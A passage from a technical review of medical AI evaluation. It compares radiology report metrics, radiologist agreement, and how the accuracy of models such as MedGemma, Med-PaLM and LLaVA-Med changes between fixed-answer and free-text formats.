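| GREEN | 0.62 to 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| CRIMSON | 0.61 to 0.71 | 0.48 | not tested |

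The figures for different X-rays come from Baharoon and colleagues, who analyzed each of the four sets of candidates separately. In their analysis, ROUGE-L appears about as good as RadGraph F1 or better. When both reports in a pair described the same X-ray, ROUGE-L ranked 50.2% of pairs correctly, which is no better than chance. RadGraph F1 ranked 65.3% correctly, GREEN 73.9% and CRIMSON 76.9%. The two analyses don't count exactly the same errors, but that is unlikely to explain such a large fall for ROUGE-L. Comparing reports on the same X-ray is also more useful to a developer who wants to know which of two models writes the better report.

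RadGraph F1 agreed with the radiologists on 67.2% of pairs of reports when they ranked them by false findings, but on only 49.7% when they ranked them by omissions. The figures for GREEN were 71.4% and 68.5%. A developer who relies on RadGraph F1 could therefore unknowingly choose a model that leaves out more findings.

Kontogeorgis and colleagues used Spearman's correlation, which is usually higher than Kendall's τ on the same data, so the last column looks slightly too favorable beside the others. They also averaged the scores of the ten reports for each X-ray before calculating the correlation. GREEN's correlation of 0.70 therefore shows that the metric can identify the X-rays on which the model did badly, which is easier than picking the best of ten reports on one X-ray. The confidence interval for CheXbert F1 runs from −0.34 to 0.09, so the study found no evidence that higher label scores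 went with better reports.

### How LLM judges do on newer tests

GREEN and CRIMSON do best in that table, but results on ReXVal don't always hold on other datasets. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges on two newer datasets. RadEval covers 148 chest X-rays with error counts by experts. RaTE-Eval covers nine types of imaging, and its experts gave each report an overall grade from 0 to 5. With three judge models, CRIMSON's τ ranged from 0.20 to 0.30, and GREEN's from 0.29 to 0.43. None of the three was GPT-5.2, which CRIMSON's developers used, and this may have put CRIMSON at a disadvantage.

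The best measure also depended on what the experts had recorded. The plain number of errors found with GREEN's prompt had a τ of 0.51 to 0.56 on RadEval, higher than any other measure, but only 0.19 to 0.25 on RaTE-Eval. This would be expected if an error count predicts other counts well but predicts overall quality less well, since a long report with three errors may be better than a short one with two.

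Judges detected false findings more reliably than omissions. Bologna and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to add one to three errors to correct reports. The judges detected most of the false findings but undercounted omissions when a report had more than one. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, the correlation (τ) between the number of errors added and the number detected was about 0.9 for false findings and 0.75 for omissions.

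On RadEval, most judges reported too many errors when radiologists had counted fewer than six and too few when radiologists had counted more. Part of this pattern would appear even with an excellent judge, because radiologists' counts vary by chance and the reports with the lowest counts include some whose errors the radiologists missed.

More reasoning did not make the judges better. Claude Opus 4.6 had a τ of 0.45 on RaTE-Eval at low reasoning effort and 0.20 at high effort. Training a judge on the experts' grades raised τ to 0.58 on RaTE-Eval, but the same judge's τ on RadEval was only 0.19. A hospital would therefore have to compare a judge's scores with its own radiologists' grades before relying on them.

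Developers of a new measure tend to report that it does best in their own comparison. *ReportQA* (2026) introduces a measure that compares answers to questions about the two reports. Its τ of 0.39 on 100 pairs was the highest of the measures tested. In *ClinFusion* (2026), the developers' own measure had the highest τ of eleven, at 0.51, on 300 X-rays and CT scans. Even at these values of τ, the measures disagreed with the radiologists about which of two examples was better in roughly a quarter to a third of comparisons, leaving ties aside.

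### Comparing the report with the image

All of these measures need a reference report, which doesn't exist yet when a model is drafting a report for a new patient. They also can't detect a finding that both the radiologist and the model missed. RadRef, the measure that Schwartz and colleagues developed, uses the image instead. MedGemma 27B estimates the probability p of each of 69 findings, with some help from another model's descriptions. Before weighting, the score for each finding is

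p − 0.75 if the report says it is present

0.25 − p if the report says it is absent

0 if the report does not mention it

On ReXVal, RadRef correctly ranked 73.1% of pairs of reports on the same image, excluding the 38% of pairs it scored equally. It came close to GREEN's result without using a reference report. But RadRef ignores which side a finding is on and how severe it is, and it depends heavily on the model that examines the image. When the researchers replaced MedGemma 27B with MedGemma 4B, agreement fell to 43.3%. If the same model wrote the report and estimated the probabilities RadRef uses, it could make the same mistake both times.

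A radiologist can check everything in a report, but radiologists often disagree. In the user study in *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists reviewed the reports, and for more than 80% of the errors and omissions that one of them flagged, neither of the others flagged the same problem. Schwartz and colleagues asked two radiologists to count errors in 200 reports, half by models and half by other radiologists. The reliability of one reader's count was 0.21, where 1 would mean that the counts reflected only differences between reports and 0 that they reflected none. If r is the reliability of one reader, the average of k readers has a reliability of

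R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The average of two readers' error counts has an estimated reliability of 0.35, and reaching 0.8 would take about 15 readers. Low reliability also limits how closely any automatic measure can match the readers' counts. If the readers' mistakes are independent, even a measure that captured the true number of errors perfectly would have a correlation of only √0.35 ≈ 0.59 with the average of two readers.

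Some measures may therefore be better than their τ values indicate. *ClinFusion* reports a coefficient of agreement, W, of 0.665 among its six radiologists. If all six ranked every case, the average Spearman correlation between two radiologists was (6 × 0.665 − 1) / 5 ≈ 0.60. The best automatic measure had a Spearman correlation with the radiologists' consensus that was nearly as high, at 0.57. However, a consensus is easier to match than one person's ranking, because averaging removes some individual differences.

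Google's review of MedGemma relied on a single radiologist who knew which reports came from the model, which may have influenced the grades.

### How style changes the score

Two reports can describe the same findings and still differ in order, vocabulary and the normal findings they mention. For report generation, Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* uses an earlier checkpoint (a version of the model saved before the final stage of training), citing RadGraph F1's sensitivity to reporting style. The earlier checkpoint wrote more like the radiologists of MIMIC-CXR, while the final one wrote more like Gemma 3. The earlier checkpoint scored 29.5 out of 100 on RadGraph F1.

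The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* gives MedGemma 1 4B a score of only 21.9 on a set of 912 images that both reports describe in the same terms. If the lower score comes from the final checkpoint, as seems likely, much of the 7.6-point gap may be due to style. Google also changed some of its prompts between the two reports, which could explain part of the gap.

An experiment by Jiang and colleagues shows more clearly that RadGraph F1 and label accuracy can move in opposite directions. They asked GPT-4o to write reports for 800 sets of X-rays from three collections, either directly or after first listing the conditions it saw. The F1 for five conditions is on the left of each pair:

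| Collection | Directly: label F1, RadGraph F1 | Conditions first: label F1, RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.27, 0.12 |
| IU X-Ray | 0.05, 0.20 | 0.16, 0.14 |
| CheXpert Plus | 0.19, 0.11 | 0.34, 0.08 |

Listing the conditions first made the labels more accurate but lowered RadGraph F1 in all three collections. A developer who looked only at RadGraph F1 would have rejected the prompt that identified more of the disease. GPT-4o did poorly with either prompt, so the experiment is evidence about the measures, not about current models.

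In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the correct medical conditions and asked it only to write the report. The labels in its text became more accurate, as expected, but word overlap with the radiologists' reports improved little. Evidently, a model can be given the correct conditions and still not phrase them as a particular hospital would.

### Gemini 3 and the difference between scales

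The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* contains the most striking contrast between label scores and text scores. All the figures are out of 100:

| Model | Label F1, Med-Gemini test set | Label F1, MAIRA test set | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.4 | 37.8 | 7.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.0 | 39.4 | 20.8 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 89.5 | 41.5 | 27.2 |

Gemini 3 Flash's label F1 of 88.4 and RadGraph F1 of 7.4 measure different things, so the 81-point gap between them doesn't show how much accuracy the model loses when it writes. Label F1 counts yes-or-no answers about five conditions, while RadGraph F1 counts matching words and relations across a whole report. As the opening example shows, a completely correct sentence can score 0.42. Switching to a different label test alone changes the apparent loss from 81 points to 30.

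Comparing models within one column makes more sense. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro are within four points of each other on both label tests, but Pro's RadGraph F1 is almost three times as high. Differences in detecting the five conditions can't explain this gap. Flash may have written in a style further from that of MIMIC-CXR, or it may have made more errors about side, severity and other findings. The published scores don't distinguish between these explanations. MedGemma was trained on MIMIC-CXR reports, so its lead over both Gemini models probably comes partly from matching their style.

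### Whether the gap is an artefact of measurement

A defender of these models could argue, with considerable support, that the whole gap between classification and free text comes from how accuracy is measured. RadGraph F1 penalizes correct paraphrases, depends on the hospital's style, and counts a true finding as an error if the radiologist left it out. The reference reports are often flawed too. Radiologists working with Kontogeorgis and colleagues judged 30 of the 97 original reports unacceptable.

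The natural way to test the argument is to have two radiologists report the same X-rays independently and score their reports against each other. MedGemma's RadGraph F1 of 0.27 would look respectable if the radiologists scored 0.35, but poor if they scored 0.70. No such score seems to have been published, so it is unclear how close 0.27 is to human performance.

The RadGraph program has an F1 of only about 0.73 to 0.82 when it extracts entities and relations. Its errors lower a perfectly faithful report's score only when the wording differs from the reference, and how much they lower it depends on how differently radiologists write. An exact copy of the reference would score 1, because the program would make the same mistakes on both texts. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* infers from the program's F1 that even a perfectly faithful report would score well below 1, which does not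 quite follow. The paper also reports that published systems for chest X-rays typically score between 0.15 and 0.49, and this range is a more useful guide.

A better test of the argument is to judge human and generated reports by the same standard, without comparing their text. Kontogeorgis and colleagues judged both against the images and found 69.1% of the original reports acceptable by their criteria, compared with 39.4% of the generated ones. Differences in wording should have had little effect, since the criteria concern whether relevant findings are correct. The study covers one model and one hospital's X-rays, and the annotated cases were not a random sample, so the 30-point difference may not apply to other models. But a difference of that size is hard to attribute to RadGraph F1 or to faulty references, because the judgments used neither.

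The objection is therefore a valid reason to doubt the size of the gap in published scores, but it does not show that the generated text is accurate. How much accuracy a model loses by writing freely also remains an open question, because Kontogeorgis and colleagues did not test their model on classification. Measuring that loss would require having the same model answer yes-or-no questions and write reports about the same images, then scoring both against the same labels.

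## What changes when the same model answers in free text

Some experiments come close to that design by giving one model the same cases twice and changing only the form of the answer, so harder images or a different model can't explain a change in the result. They don't involve full reports, but they help separate three explanations for a missing or wrong finding in free text.

When a model leaves a finding out of its free text, it may not have detected the finding, in which case no question will recover it. It may have detected the finding but not stated it, in which case a more direct question, or a classifier trained on the model's internal vectors, should recover it. Or it may be able to pick the right answer from a list but not produce it unaided, in which case its accuracy should fall without the list.

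### One word or free text

*Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues, 2026) tested two medical models, MedGemma 4B and LLaVA-Med v1.5, and two general-purpose models, Gemma 3 4B and LLaVA v1.6. The models had to detect tumors in brain scans, pneumonia in chest X-rays, skin cancer in magnified photographs of moles, and invasive ductal carcinoma, a common breast cancer, in microscope images of breast tissue. There were 100 images for each diagnosis, half of them showing the disease.

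The researchers worded each question in six ways and asked every version twice, with and without an instruction to answer in one word. This produced 19,200 responses. The temperature was zero, so random sampling did not cause the differences between them. GPT-5.1 sorted the responses into yes, no and non-committal. Non-committal responses, which include refusals and answers that hedged equally in both directions, count as incorrect in the main F1 score.

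| Model | F1, one word | F1, free text | Non-committal, one word | Non-committal, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 59 | 42 | 1% | 38% |
| LLaVA | 38 | 12 | 0% | 72% |
| LLaVA-Med | 38 | 31 | 0% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 54 | 62 | 22% | 20% |

These are the paper's summary figures. Averaging the separate results for each wording gives slightly different numbers, including an F1 of about 59 for Gemma's free text, but every change is in the same direction.

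MedGemma lost 17 points mainly because many of its free-text answers were non-committal. Averaged over all the wordings, right answers fell from 64% in one-word form to 44% in free text, while wrong answers fell from 36% to 21%. Another 36% of the free-text answers were non-committal. Of those that did commit, 68% were right, about the same as the 64% for one-word answers. The paper's summary shows a smaller fall in wrong answers, from 32% to 27%. LLaVA changed in the same way but more severely, with right answers falling from 58% to 17% and wrong ones from 42% to 11%.

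The difference is clearest for the question "Does this image contain pneumonia?" When asked for a one-word answer, MedGemma was correct for 72 of the 100 X-rays, but in free text it gave a non-committal answer for all 100. Guessing would have produced about 50 correct one-word answers, so the model must have detected something relevant in the images. This supports the second explanation.

Some of this hedging may be reasonable. Doctors often can't distinguish pneumonia from other causes of a shadow in the lung from an X-ray alone, so they also rely on symptoms. A response that described the shadow but declined to name its cause could be useful in a report, but the scoring would put it in the same group as a flat refusal.

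Free text also led to false statements in some cases. When the researchers added a list of signs to consider, such as consolidation, MedGemma gave a definite answer for every X-ray, both in one word and in free text. It was right 76 times in one word but only 50 times in free text. The published accuracy and F1 imply that it reported pneumonia on 28 X-rays when answering in one word and on nearly 90 in free text. False alarms rose from one to more than 40, although the images and the question were the same.

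Gemma's higher F1 also doesn't reflect better diagnosis. When asked directly about pneumonia and told to answer in one word, it avoided answering for 84 X-rays and got 15 right and one wrong, for an F1 of 15. Without the one-word instruction, it reported pneumonia on all 100. Its F1 rose to 67, which any model would get by always answering yes when half the images show the disease. The version that scored 15 would be much more useful to a hospital, which could send the 84 unanswered cases to a radiologist.

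### Wording and the order of options

The wording of a fixed-answer question can matter as much as whether the model answers in one word or free text. McLaughlin and colleagues gave MedGemma the options "Pneumonia" and "No Pneumonia" in both orders. When it answered in one word, its accuracy was 56% with "Pneumonia" first and 75% with "Pneumonia" second. The F1 scores imply that it identified 6 of the 50 pneumonia cases in the first order and 25 in the second, with no false alarms in either.

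LLaVA was even more sensitive to the order of the answer options on the skin cancer images. The published figures imply that it called 99 of the 100 moles malignant when "Malignant" was the second option, but only one when it was the first. Its accuracy was close to 50% both times, so the reversal would not have been visible from accuracy alone. LLaVA-Med's one-word answers on pneumonia depended on the type of question. It chose "No Pneumonia" for every X-ray when given two options, but reported pneumonia for every X-ray when asked directly whether the image contained it.

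Larger tests show that the position the bias favors varies by model. *MedProb* (Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios, 2026) moved the correct option to the first or last place in questions about medical images. InternVL3-1B, a small general-purpose model, was 10.5 points more accurate when the correct option came first, while an early version of LLaVA was 7.3 points more accurate when it came last. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a much larger model, the difference was only 0.4 points. The bias may therefore be less serious in larger models, although one model is too few to establish this.

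In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) argue that a single accuracy score on medical multiple-choice questions is a poor measure of competence because models change their answers. The same instability makes it hard to give one number for the effect of free text. MedGemma's accuracy on pneumonia varied by 20 points among the six one-word prompts. A developer who compared one fixed-answer prompt with one free-text prompt could find a large loss, a small loss or even a gain, depending on the prompts chosen.

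Listing the options also made MedGemma commit to an answer more often, even without the one-word instruction. When the published results are averaged by question type, about 6% of its free-text answers were non-committal when the prompt listed two options, compared with about 50% when it did not. A question about whether an image contains pneumonia already names the disease, so adding "Pneumonia" and "No Pneumonia" provides no medical information that would make the right answer easier to recognize. The options mainly indicate that the user expects a choice.

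### A description first, then a diagnosis

McLaughlin and colleagues ran a second test of whether the models detected more than their answers showed. Each model described an image in detail for an imagined physician, using a prompt that named the suspected disease in only one of its two versions. GPT-5.1 then received only the description and answered yes or no. If the description contained the relevant evidence, GPT-5.1 could make a diagnosis that the original model had avoided.

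On tasks of intermediate difficulty, the researchers report F1 scores 10 to 23 points higher than the average from the one-word questions. Gemma's F1 rose from 42 to 65 on skin cancer and from 54 to 65 on pneumonia. MedGemma gained less, going from 59 to 64 on pneumonia and from 83 to 84 on brain tumors, where its one-word answers were already good. On breast tissue, all the models stayed near chance.

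Gemma's gains are weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than they appear. An F1 of 65 is slightly below the 67 GPT-5.1 would have scored by always answering yes. Many of Gemma's one-word answers were also non-committal, which lowered the scores used for comparison. On the images where it gave a definite answer, its F1 was already 71 for skin cancer and 76 for pneumonia. Those images may have been easier than the rest, but much of the improvement probably came from requiring GPT-5.1 to give a verdict, not from details found only in the descriptions.

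The breast tissue results best fit the first explanation, that the image vectors lacked the necessary information. MedGemma was right only 51% of the time when it answered in one word, and neither a longer answer nor having GPT-5.1 interpret its description helped. This doesn't prove the explanation, because a description could omit a feature that the encoder had captured, but it does mean that a developer could not expect to solve the problem by rewording the question.

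The researchers directly measured how well each encoder's vectors separated images with and without the disease, on a scale where 1 means clearly separate groups and 0 means heavily overlapping ones. The average was 0.10 for brain tumors and 0.026 for chest X-rays. The measure reflects every difference between the images, including the patient's size and position, so the low value for chest X-rays doesn't show that the encoders missed pneumonia. Comparing the image vectors with the vectors of label texts is less affected by such differences, and by that method MedGemma's encoder reaches an average AUC of 0.844 on chest X-ray findings.

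### Predicting answers from internal states

Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained classifiers on vectors from inside the decoder, which has a series of layers. Each layer produces a new vector for every token. The researchers took the vector h of the last token in the prompt, just before the model would start writing, and fitted

p(option | h) = softmax(W·h + b)

The classifier is a linear probe that scores several options and uses softmax to turn the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The researchers trained one probe for each layer on up to 1,000 labeled questions, chose the best layer on separate validation data, and left the model unchanged.

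They compared the probe with two ways of using the model's own output. One took the option from the text the model generated. The other calculated how probable the model considered each option and chose the highest, so that refusals and badly formatted answers could not affect the result. All three methods used the same closed questions with listed options. The table gives the average accuracy over PathVQA, SLAKE and VQA-RAD:

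| Model | Generated text | Most probable option | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B (early version) | 45.9% | 51.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 65.4% | 69.0% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 68.1% | 72.3% | 81.4% |
| Average | 59.8% | 64.4% | 78.6% |

Models did 4.6 points better on average when scoring the options than when generating text, and the probe gained another 14.2 points. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the models are limited mainly by how testers draw out their knowledge rather than by what they know, which would strongly support the second explanation.

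However, the probe learned from hundreds of answers to questions in the same dataset, while the models had no such training. To measure how much the images contributed, the researchers retrained the probe with blank images. It still got 67% to 68% of the SLAKE and VQA-RAD questions right. On VQA-RAD, this was about as accurate as the text that Llama and Qwen generated with the real images (66.5% and 68.8%). The real images raised the probe's accuracy by 7 to 16 points, so the internal states contain visual information, but much of the probe's success came from the questions and from patterns in the dataset's answers.

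The probes also transferred poorly. One trained on PathVQA with the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL got 84% of PathVQA questions right but only 57% on SLAKE and 53% on VQA-RAD. The model's own generated answers scored 78% and 65% on those two datasets. If the probe had found a general signal for the correct answer, it should have kept more of its advantage on new questions.

The comparison is fairer when the text-generating model is also trained on the task. The researchers fine-tuned two models on each dataset's full training set and then trained probes on a subset of the same questions. The probes led by about 5 points on SLAKE (84.7% compared with 79.5%) and 11 points on VQA-RAD (70.3% compared with 59.5%). On PathVQA, where the original gap had been largest, generated text matched the probe. These results still support the idea that a model can fail to state something it has detected, but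 the effect is smaller and less consistent than it appeared in the first comparison.

### Exam questions without the options

Experiments with written medical exams test the third explanation more directly because, without images, a failure to detect a finding cannot explain the result. In *It is Too Many Options* (Singh, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B answered paired multiple-choice and free-response questions. On average, their accuracy was 39.4 points lower in free response. The study later appeared in *Scientific Reports* as *The pitfalls of multiple-choice questions in generative AI and medical education* (2025).

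Human accuracy also fell, by 22.3 points, so much of the models' loss may occur because recalling an answer is harder than recognizing it. The models lost 17 points more than people did, which suggests that the models relied more on the answer options. This difference is only a rough estimate of that extra reliance, because the size of a drop also depends on the starting score.

Singh and colleagues then hid more and more of each question. With the whole question hidden, GPT-4o still chose the right option 37.3% of the time, and the three models averaged 6.7 points above chance. Their free-response accuracy was close to zero. The models could therefore infer some answers from the options alone, but this advantage is much smaller than the 39-point fall.

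Newer models show a similar loss. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave twelve models 2,576 exam questions with and without the answer options. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the free-text answers. A veterinarian reviewed 50 of its grades and agreed with 49.

| Model | With options | Without options | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | 65.9% | 23.9 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6% | 60.7% | 28.9 |
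| MedGemma 27B | 86.1% | 48.5% | 37.6 |
| MedGemma 4B | 78.8% | 38.8% | 40.0 |
| Average of all twelve | 82.3% | 50.9% | 31.3 |

Random guessing explains only a little of the average drop in accuracy from multiple choice to free text. If a model can answer a share k of four-option questions correctly without guessing, and guesses at random on the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. An accuracy of 82.3% then means that k is about 76%, so guessing adds about 6 points. Partial knowledge probably matters more. A model that can rule out two options has an even chance of choosing correctly, but it may not be able to produce the answer without seeing the options.

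Some questions also become unfair without their answer options. One asks for "the true statement" about a particular baby tooth, but a model could give many true statements. A drop in score on such questions is weak evidence about the model's medical knowledge.

Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that models trained on medical data rely more on the answer options, since the two MedGemma models lost the most points without them. Some models may also have done worse partly because they wrote out much less reasoning. MedGemma 27B used about 1,600 tokens per question with the options and about 180 without them, including the prompt. MedGemma 4B and Qwen 3.5 9B cut their token use by similar proportions, and these three models had the largest drops in score. Shorter reasoning can't explain the whole effect, because Qwen 3.7 Plus still used about three quarters as many tokens without the options and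 lost 29 points.

The third explanation therefore has good support for text questions, but the evidence for image questions is weaker. Nourbakhsh and colleagues gave two general-purpose models 100 questions from OmniMedVQA without the answer options. Llama 3.2 11B got 15% right and Qwen2.5-VL 7B got 9%. Three other models, choosing among four options, got 62% to 68% right on a larger sample from the same collection. The comparison is rough because the models differ, and scoring answers by strict wording match could explain some of the gap.

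The researchers also generated several answers to each open question. Even always choosing the best one would have raised accuracy only to 27% for Llama and 19% for Qwen, because for most questions none of the answers counted as correct.

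## Med-PaLM, LLaVA-Med, MedGemma and general-purpose models compared

The experiments in the last section changed the form of the answer but kept the model the same. For several medical models, developers' own evaluations also include doctors' grades of the free text, which the table lists beside fixed-answer scores. Models marked "Historical" were released before 2025, so their results show how the problem developed but not what current systems can do.

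| Model | Released | Fixed answers | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Med-PaLM (text only) | 2022, historical | 67.2% on MedQA | 92.6% of long answers agreed with scientific consensus; 18.7% had incorrect or inappropriate content |
| Med-PaLM M | 2023, historical | Label F1 of 41.6 on MIMIC-CXR | RadGraph F1 of 26.7; about 0.25 clinically significant errors per report |
| LLaVA-Med | 2023, historical | 84% on closed VQA-RAD questions, after tuning on that dataset | 62% recall on open VQA-RAD questions, after the same tuning |
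| MedGemma 1 4B | 2025 | Label F1 of 88.9 or 40.5 on MIMIC-CXR, depending on the test set | RadGraph F1 of 21.9 or 29.5, depending on the checkpoint and prompt; 81% of reports led to the same or a better decision |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | January 2026 | Label F1 of 89.5 or 41.5 | RadGraph F1 of 27.2 |
| MedGemma 2 | December 2026 | 82.3% on MedQA (small version) | Above 94% on questions about supplied documents |
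| Gemini 3 Pro (general-purpose) | 2025 | Label F1 of 85.0 or 39.4 | RadGraph F1 of 20.8 |

The last column can't be used to rank the models, because the doctors answered different questions about each one and even the RadGraph F1 scores come from different sets of X-rays. The table is more useful read across, one model at a time.

### Med-PaLM and its base model

Med-PaLM is the clearest case of free text changing while an exam score stays the same. In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (2023), Singhal, Azizi and colleagues at Google started with Flan-PaLM, a general-purpose language model with 540 billion parameters. It answered 67.6% of the MedQA questions correctly, more than 17 points above the previous best. But when it wrote long answers to 140 questions of the kind patients ask, clinicians judged that only 61.9% of the answers agreed with scientific consensus, compared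 with 92.9% of answers written by clinicians.

To improve the prose, the researchers used a method called instruction prompt tuning. They left all 540 billion parameters unchanged and placed 100 extra vectors, P, in front of each question q. Training adjusted only these vectors, to reduce the loss on example answers y that clinicians had written or approved:

L(P) = −Σₜ log p(y_t | y_<t, P, q)

Med-PaLM was produced by training 100 vectors of 18,432 numbers each. That is about 1.84 million numbers, or roughly three for every million parameters in the model. The training used only 40 examples.

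| | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA accuracy | 67.6% | 67.2% | not tested |
| Agrees with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| Could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |

Forty examples are too few to teach a model much medicine, and the MedQA score suggests that they didn't, but they could teach it what a good answer contains. Flan-PaLM left important information out of nearly half its answers, Med-PaLM out of about 15%, and the clinicians out of 11%. This fits the explanation that a model can have information stored and still leave it out of its answers.

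The tuning greatly reduced omissions but had no measurable effect on false statements. The share of answers with incorrect or inappropriate content rose from 16.1% to 18.7%, a difference of about four answers out of 140, which could be chance. Med-PaLM still wrote such content about 13 times as often as the clinicians. An answer can agree with consensus overall and still contain a wrong detail, and a fuller answer has more room for one.

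Med-PaLM 2 followed the same pattern with a higher score, 86.5% on MedQA. In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), Singhal, Tu and colleagues had physicians compare its answers to 1,066 consumer questions with answers by other physicians. The raters preferred the model's answers on eight of nine criteria but rated them worse for inaccurate or irrelevant content.

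### What radiologists preferred in Med-PaLM M's reports

*Towards Generalist Biomedical AI* (Tu, Azizi and colleagues, 2023) describes Med-PaLM M, the version of Med-PaLM that reads images. The researchers built it by adapting PaLM-E, a Google model that accepts images and text, to perform 14 medical tasks with a single set of parameters. They trained versions with 12, 84 and 562 billion parameters.

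On MIMIC-CXR, the best label F1 was 41.6, and the best RadGraph F1 for written reports was 26.7, from the 84-billion-parameter version of Med-PaLM M. The largest version scored slightly lower on reports, so a much bigger decoder did not by itself produce better ones.

Radiologists also compared the model's reports on 246 chest X-rays with the original radiologists' reports. They preferred the model's in up to 40.5% of cases, depending on the version. If the reports were equally good, the figure would be about 50%. This was a strong result for 2023, and much closer to human performance than a RadGraph F1 of 26.7 seems to imply.

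A preferred report can still be unsafe, because a reader may favor a clear report that misses something over a confusing one that misses more. The model averaged about 0.25 clinically significant errors per report, so at most about a quarter of the reports contained any. At that rate, a hospital that used such a model for 200 X-rays a day would need to find about 50 significant errors a day, and nothing in the text would indicate where they were.

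### LLaVA-Med and tuning on each dataset

LLaVA-Med shows how much training on a VQA dataset can raise a model's score on that dataset. In *LLaVA-Med* (2023), Li, Wong and colleagues at Microsoft first used 600,000 captioned biomedical figures to train only the layer that converts the encoder's vectors into a form the decoder can use. They then trained that layer and the decoder on 60,000 conversations about figures. Training took less than 15 hours in total on eight GPUs.

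GPT-4 had written the conversations from the captions and from sentences in the papers that mention the figures, without access to the figures themselves. This made training cheap, but a caption may include facts that are not visible in the image, such as the result of a later biopsy. A model trained on answers containing such facts learns to state more than the image supports, for much the same reason that models trained on radiology reports refer to earlier scans.

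The researchers tested the model on three question datasets before and after fine-tuning it on each one's training questions. They scored closed questions by accuracy and open ones by recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer.

| Dataset | Closed, before | Closed, after | Open, before | Open, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 61% | 84% | 28% | 62% |
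| SLAKE | 52% | 85% | 39% | 83% |
| PathVQA | 54% | 91% | 12% | 38% |

Tuning raised the closed scores from close to the 50% expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions to what looked like expert level. Some of the gain may be real skill at reading these images, but some must come from learning which answers each dataset favors. VQA-RAD's official split also lets a model train on the test images. PathVQA has the widest gap between closed and open answers, 91% and 38%, though its poor reference answers make the 38% hard to interpret.

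Li and colleagues tested LLaVA-Med's conversational ability by having GPT-4 grade its replies against those of a text-only GPT-4 that had read the caption. LLaVA-Med's grade was 50.2% of the reference's overall, compared with 36.1% for LLaVA, its base model. These percentages compare grades and don't measure how many statements were correct. LLaVA-Med did better on specific questions (55%) than on requests for a detailed description (36%), and a radiology report is closer to a description.

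LLaVA-Med did worse in later tests by other researchers. Yan and colleagues reported that LLaVA-Med v1.5 scored below chance on ProbMed's paired questions about findings. In McLaughlin and colleagues' experiment, its one-word answers about pneumonia depended more on the form of the question than on the X-ray. Neither group had tuned the model on its test questions. The contrast with the scores after tuning suggests that little of what LLaVA-Med learned from each dataset carried over to questions written by someone else.

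### One radiologist's review of MedGemma 1

Google tested whether a doctor would make the same decision after reading MedGemma 1's report as after reading the original, which is closer to what a hospital needs to know. In the *MedGemma Technical Report*, the model generated reports for 306 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. One radiologist, who knew which reports came from the model, compared each with the original and judged that 81% would have led to the same or a better clinical decision.

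The remaining 19%, about 58 reports, would have led to a worse decision. With 306 cases, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 77% to 85%, which accounts for sampling error but not for differences between radiologists or any bias from knowing which report was the model's.

The radiologist rated the reports themselves lower, judging 68% of the model's reports on normal X-rays and 49% of those on abnormal ones to be equal to or better than the original. The overall share is therefore at most 68%, so at least 13% of the reports (81 minus 68) were worse than the original without making the decision worse. Omitting a detail that needs no treatment would have this effect.

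Normal X-rays are the easier case for a model inclined towards stock phrases, because a standard normal report is usually correct for them. A single average therefore depends on which patients a hospital sees. If a share a of its X-rays is abnormal, and the two rates stay the same, the expected share of reports equal to or better than the original is

0.49a + 0.68(1 − a) = 0.68 − 0.19a

This gives 66% for a screening clinic where 10% of X-rays are abnormal and 51% for an intensive care unit where 90% are. Reports are most often worse for the patients who most need accurate ones.

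The 49% figure would be easier to judge alongside a second radiologist's score. Even an equally skilled radiologist would not match or beat the original report every time, and the original reports contain errors too, as Kontogeorgis and colleagues found with the same kind of data. But a second radiologist would probably not do much worse than the first on abnormal X-rays, so the low figure for abnormal cases is hard to explain by errors in the originals alone.

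Google also fine-tuned MedGemma 4B for chest X-ray reports, and its RadGraph F1 rose from 29.5 to 30.3. Google Research describes the result as state of the art. The Decoder's *Google unveils MedGemma, an open source AI model suite for medical applications* interprets the increase as a sign that the model better captures essential clinical information. A gain of 0.8 points is too small to support that reading, since the model could equally have achieved it by imitating the dataset's wording more closely.

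### MedGemma 1.5 and the same image vectors

Between MedGemma 1 and 1.5, the scores for radiology images moved in different directions:

| Test | MedGemma 1 4B | MedGemma 1.5 4B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR labels, Med-Gemini test set | 88.9 | 89.5 | +0.6 |
| MIMIC-CXR labels, MAIRA test set | 40.5 | 41.5 | +1.0 |
| VQA-RAD, token F1 | 49.9 | 48.1 | −1.8 |
| SLAKE, token F1 | 72.3 | 59.8 | −12.5 |
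| MIMIC-CXR reports, RadGraph F1 | 21.9 | 27.2 | +5.3 |

Both versions use the same frozen encoder, so the changes must come from the decoder's training or from the prompts, which Google also revised. The score for written reports rose by about a quarter, while the label scores hardly moved. A developer who followed only the label scores would have concluded that the two versions performed the same on chest X-rays.

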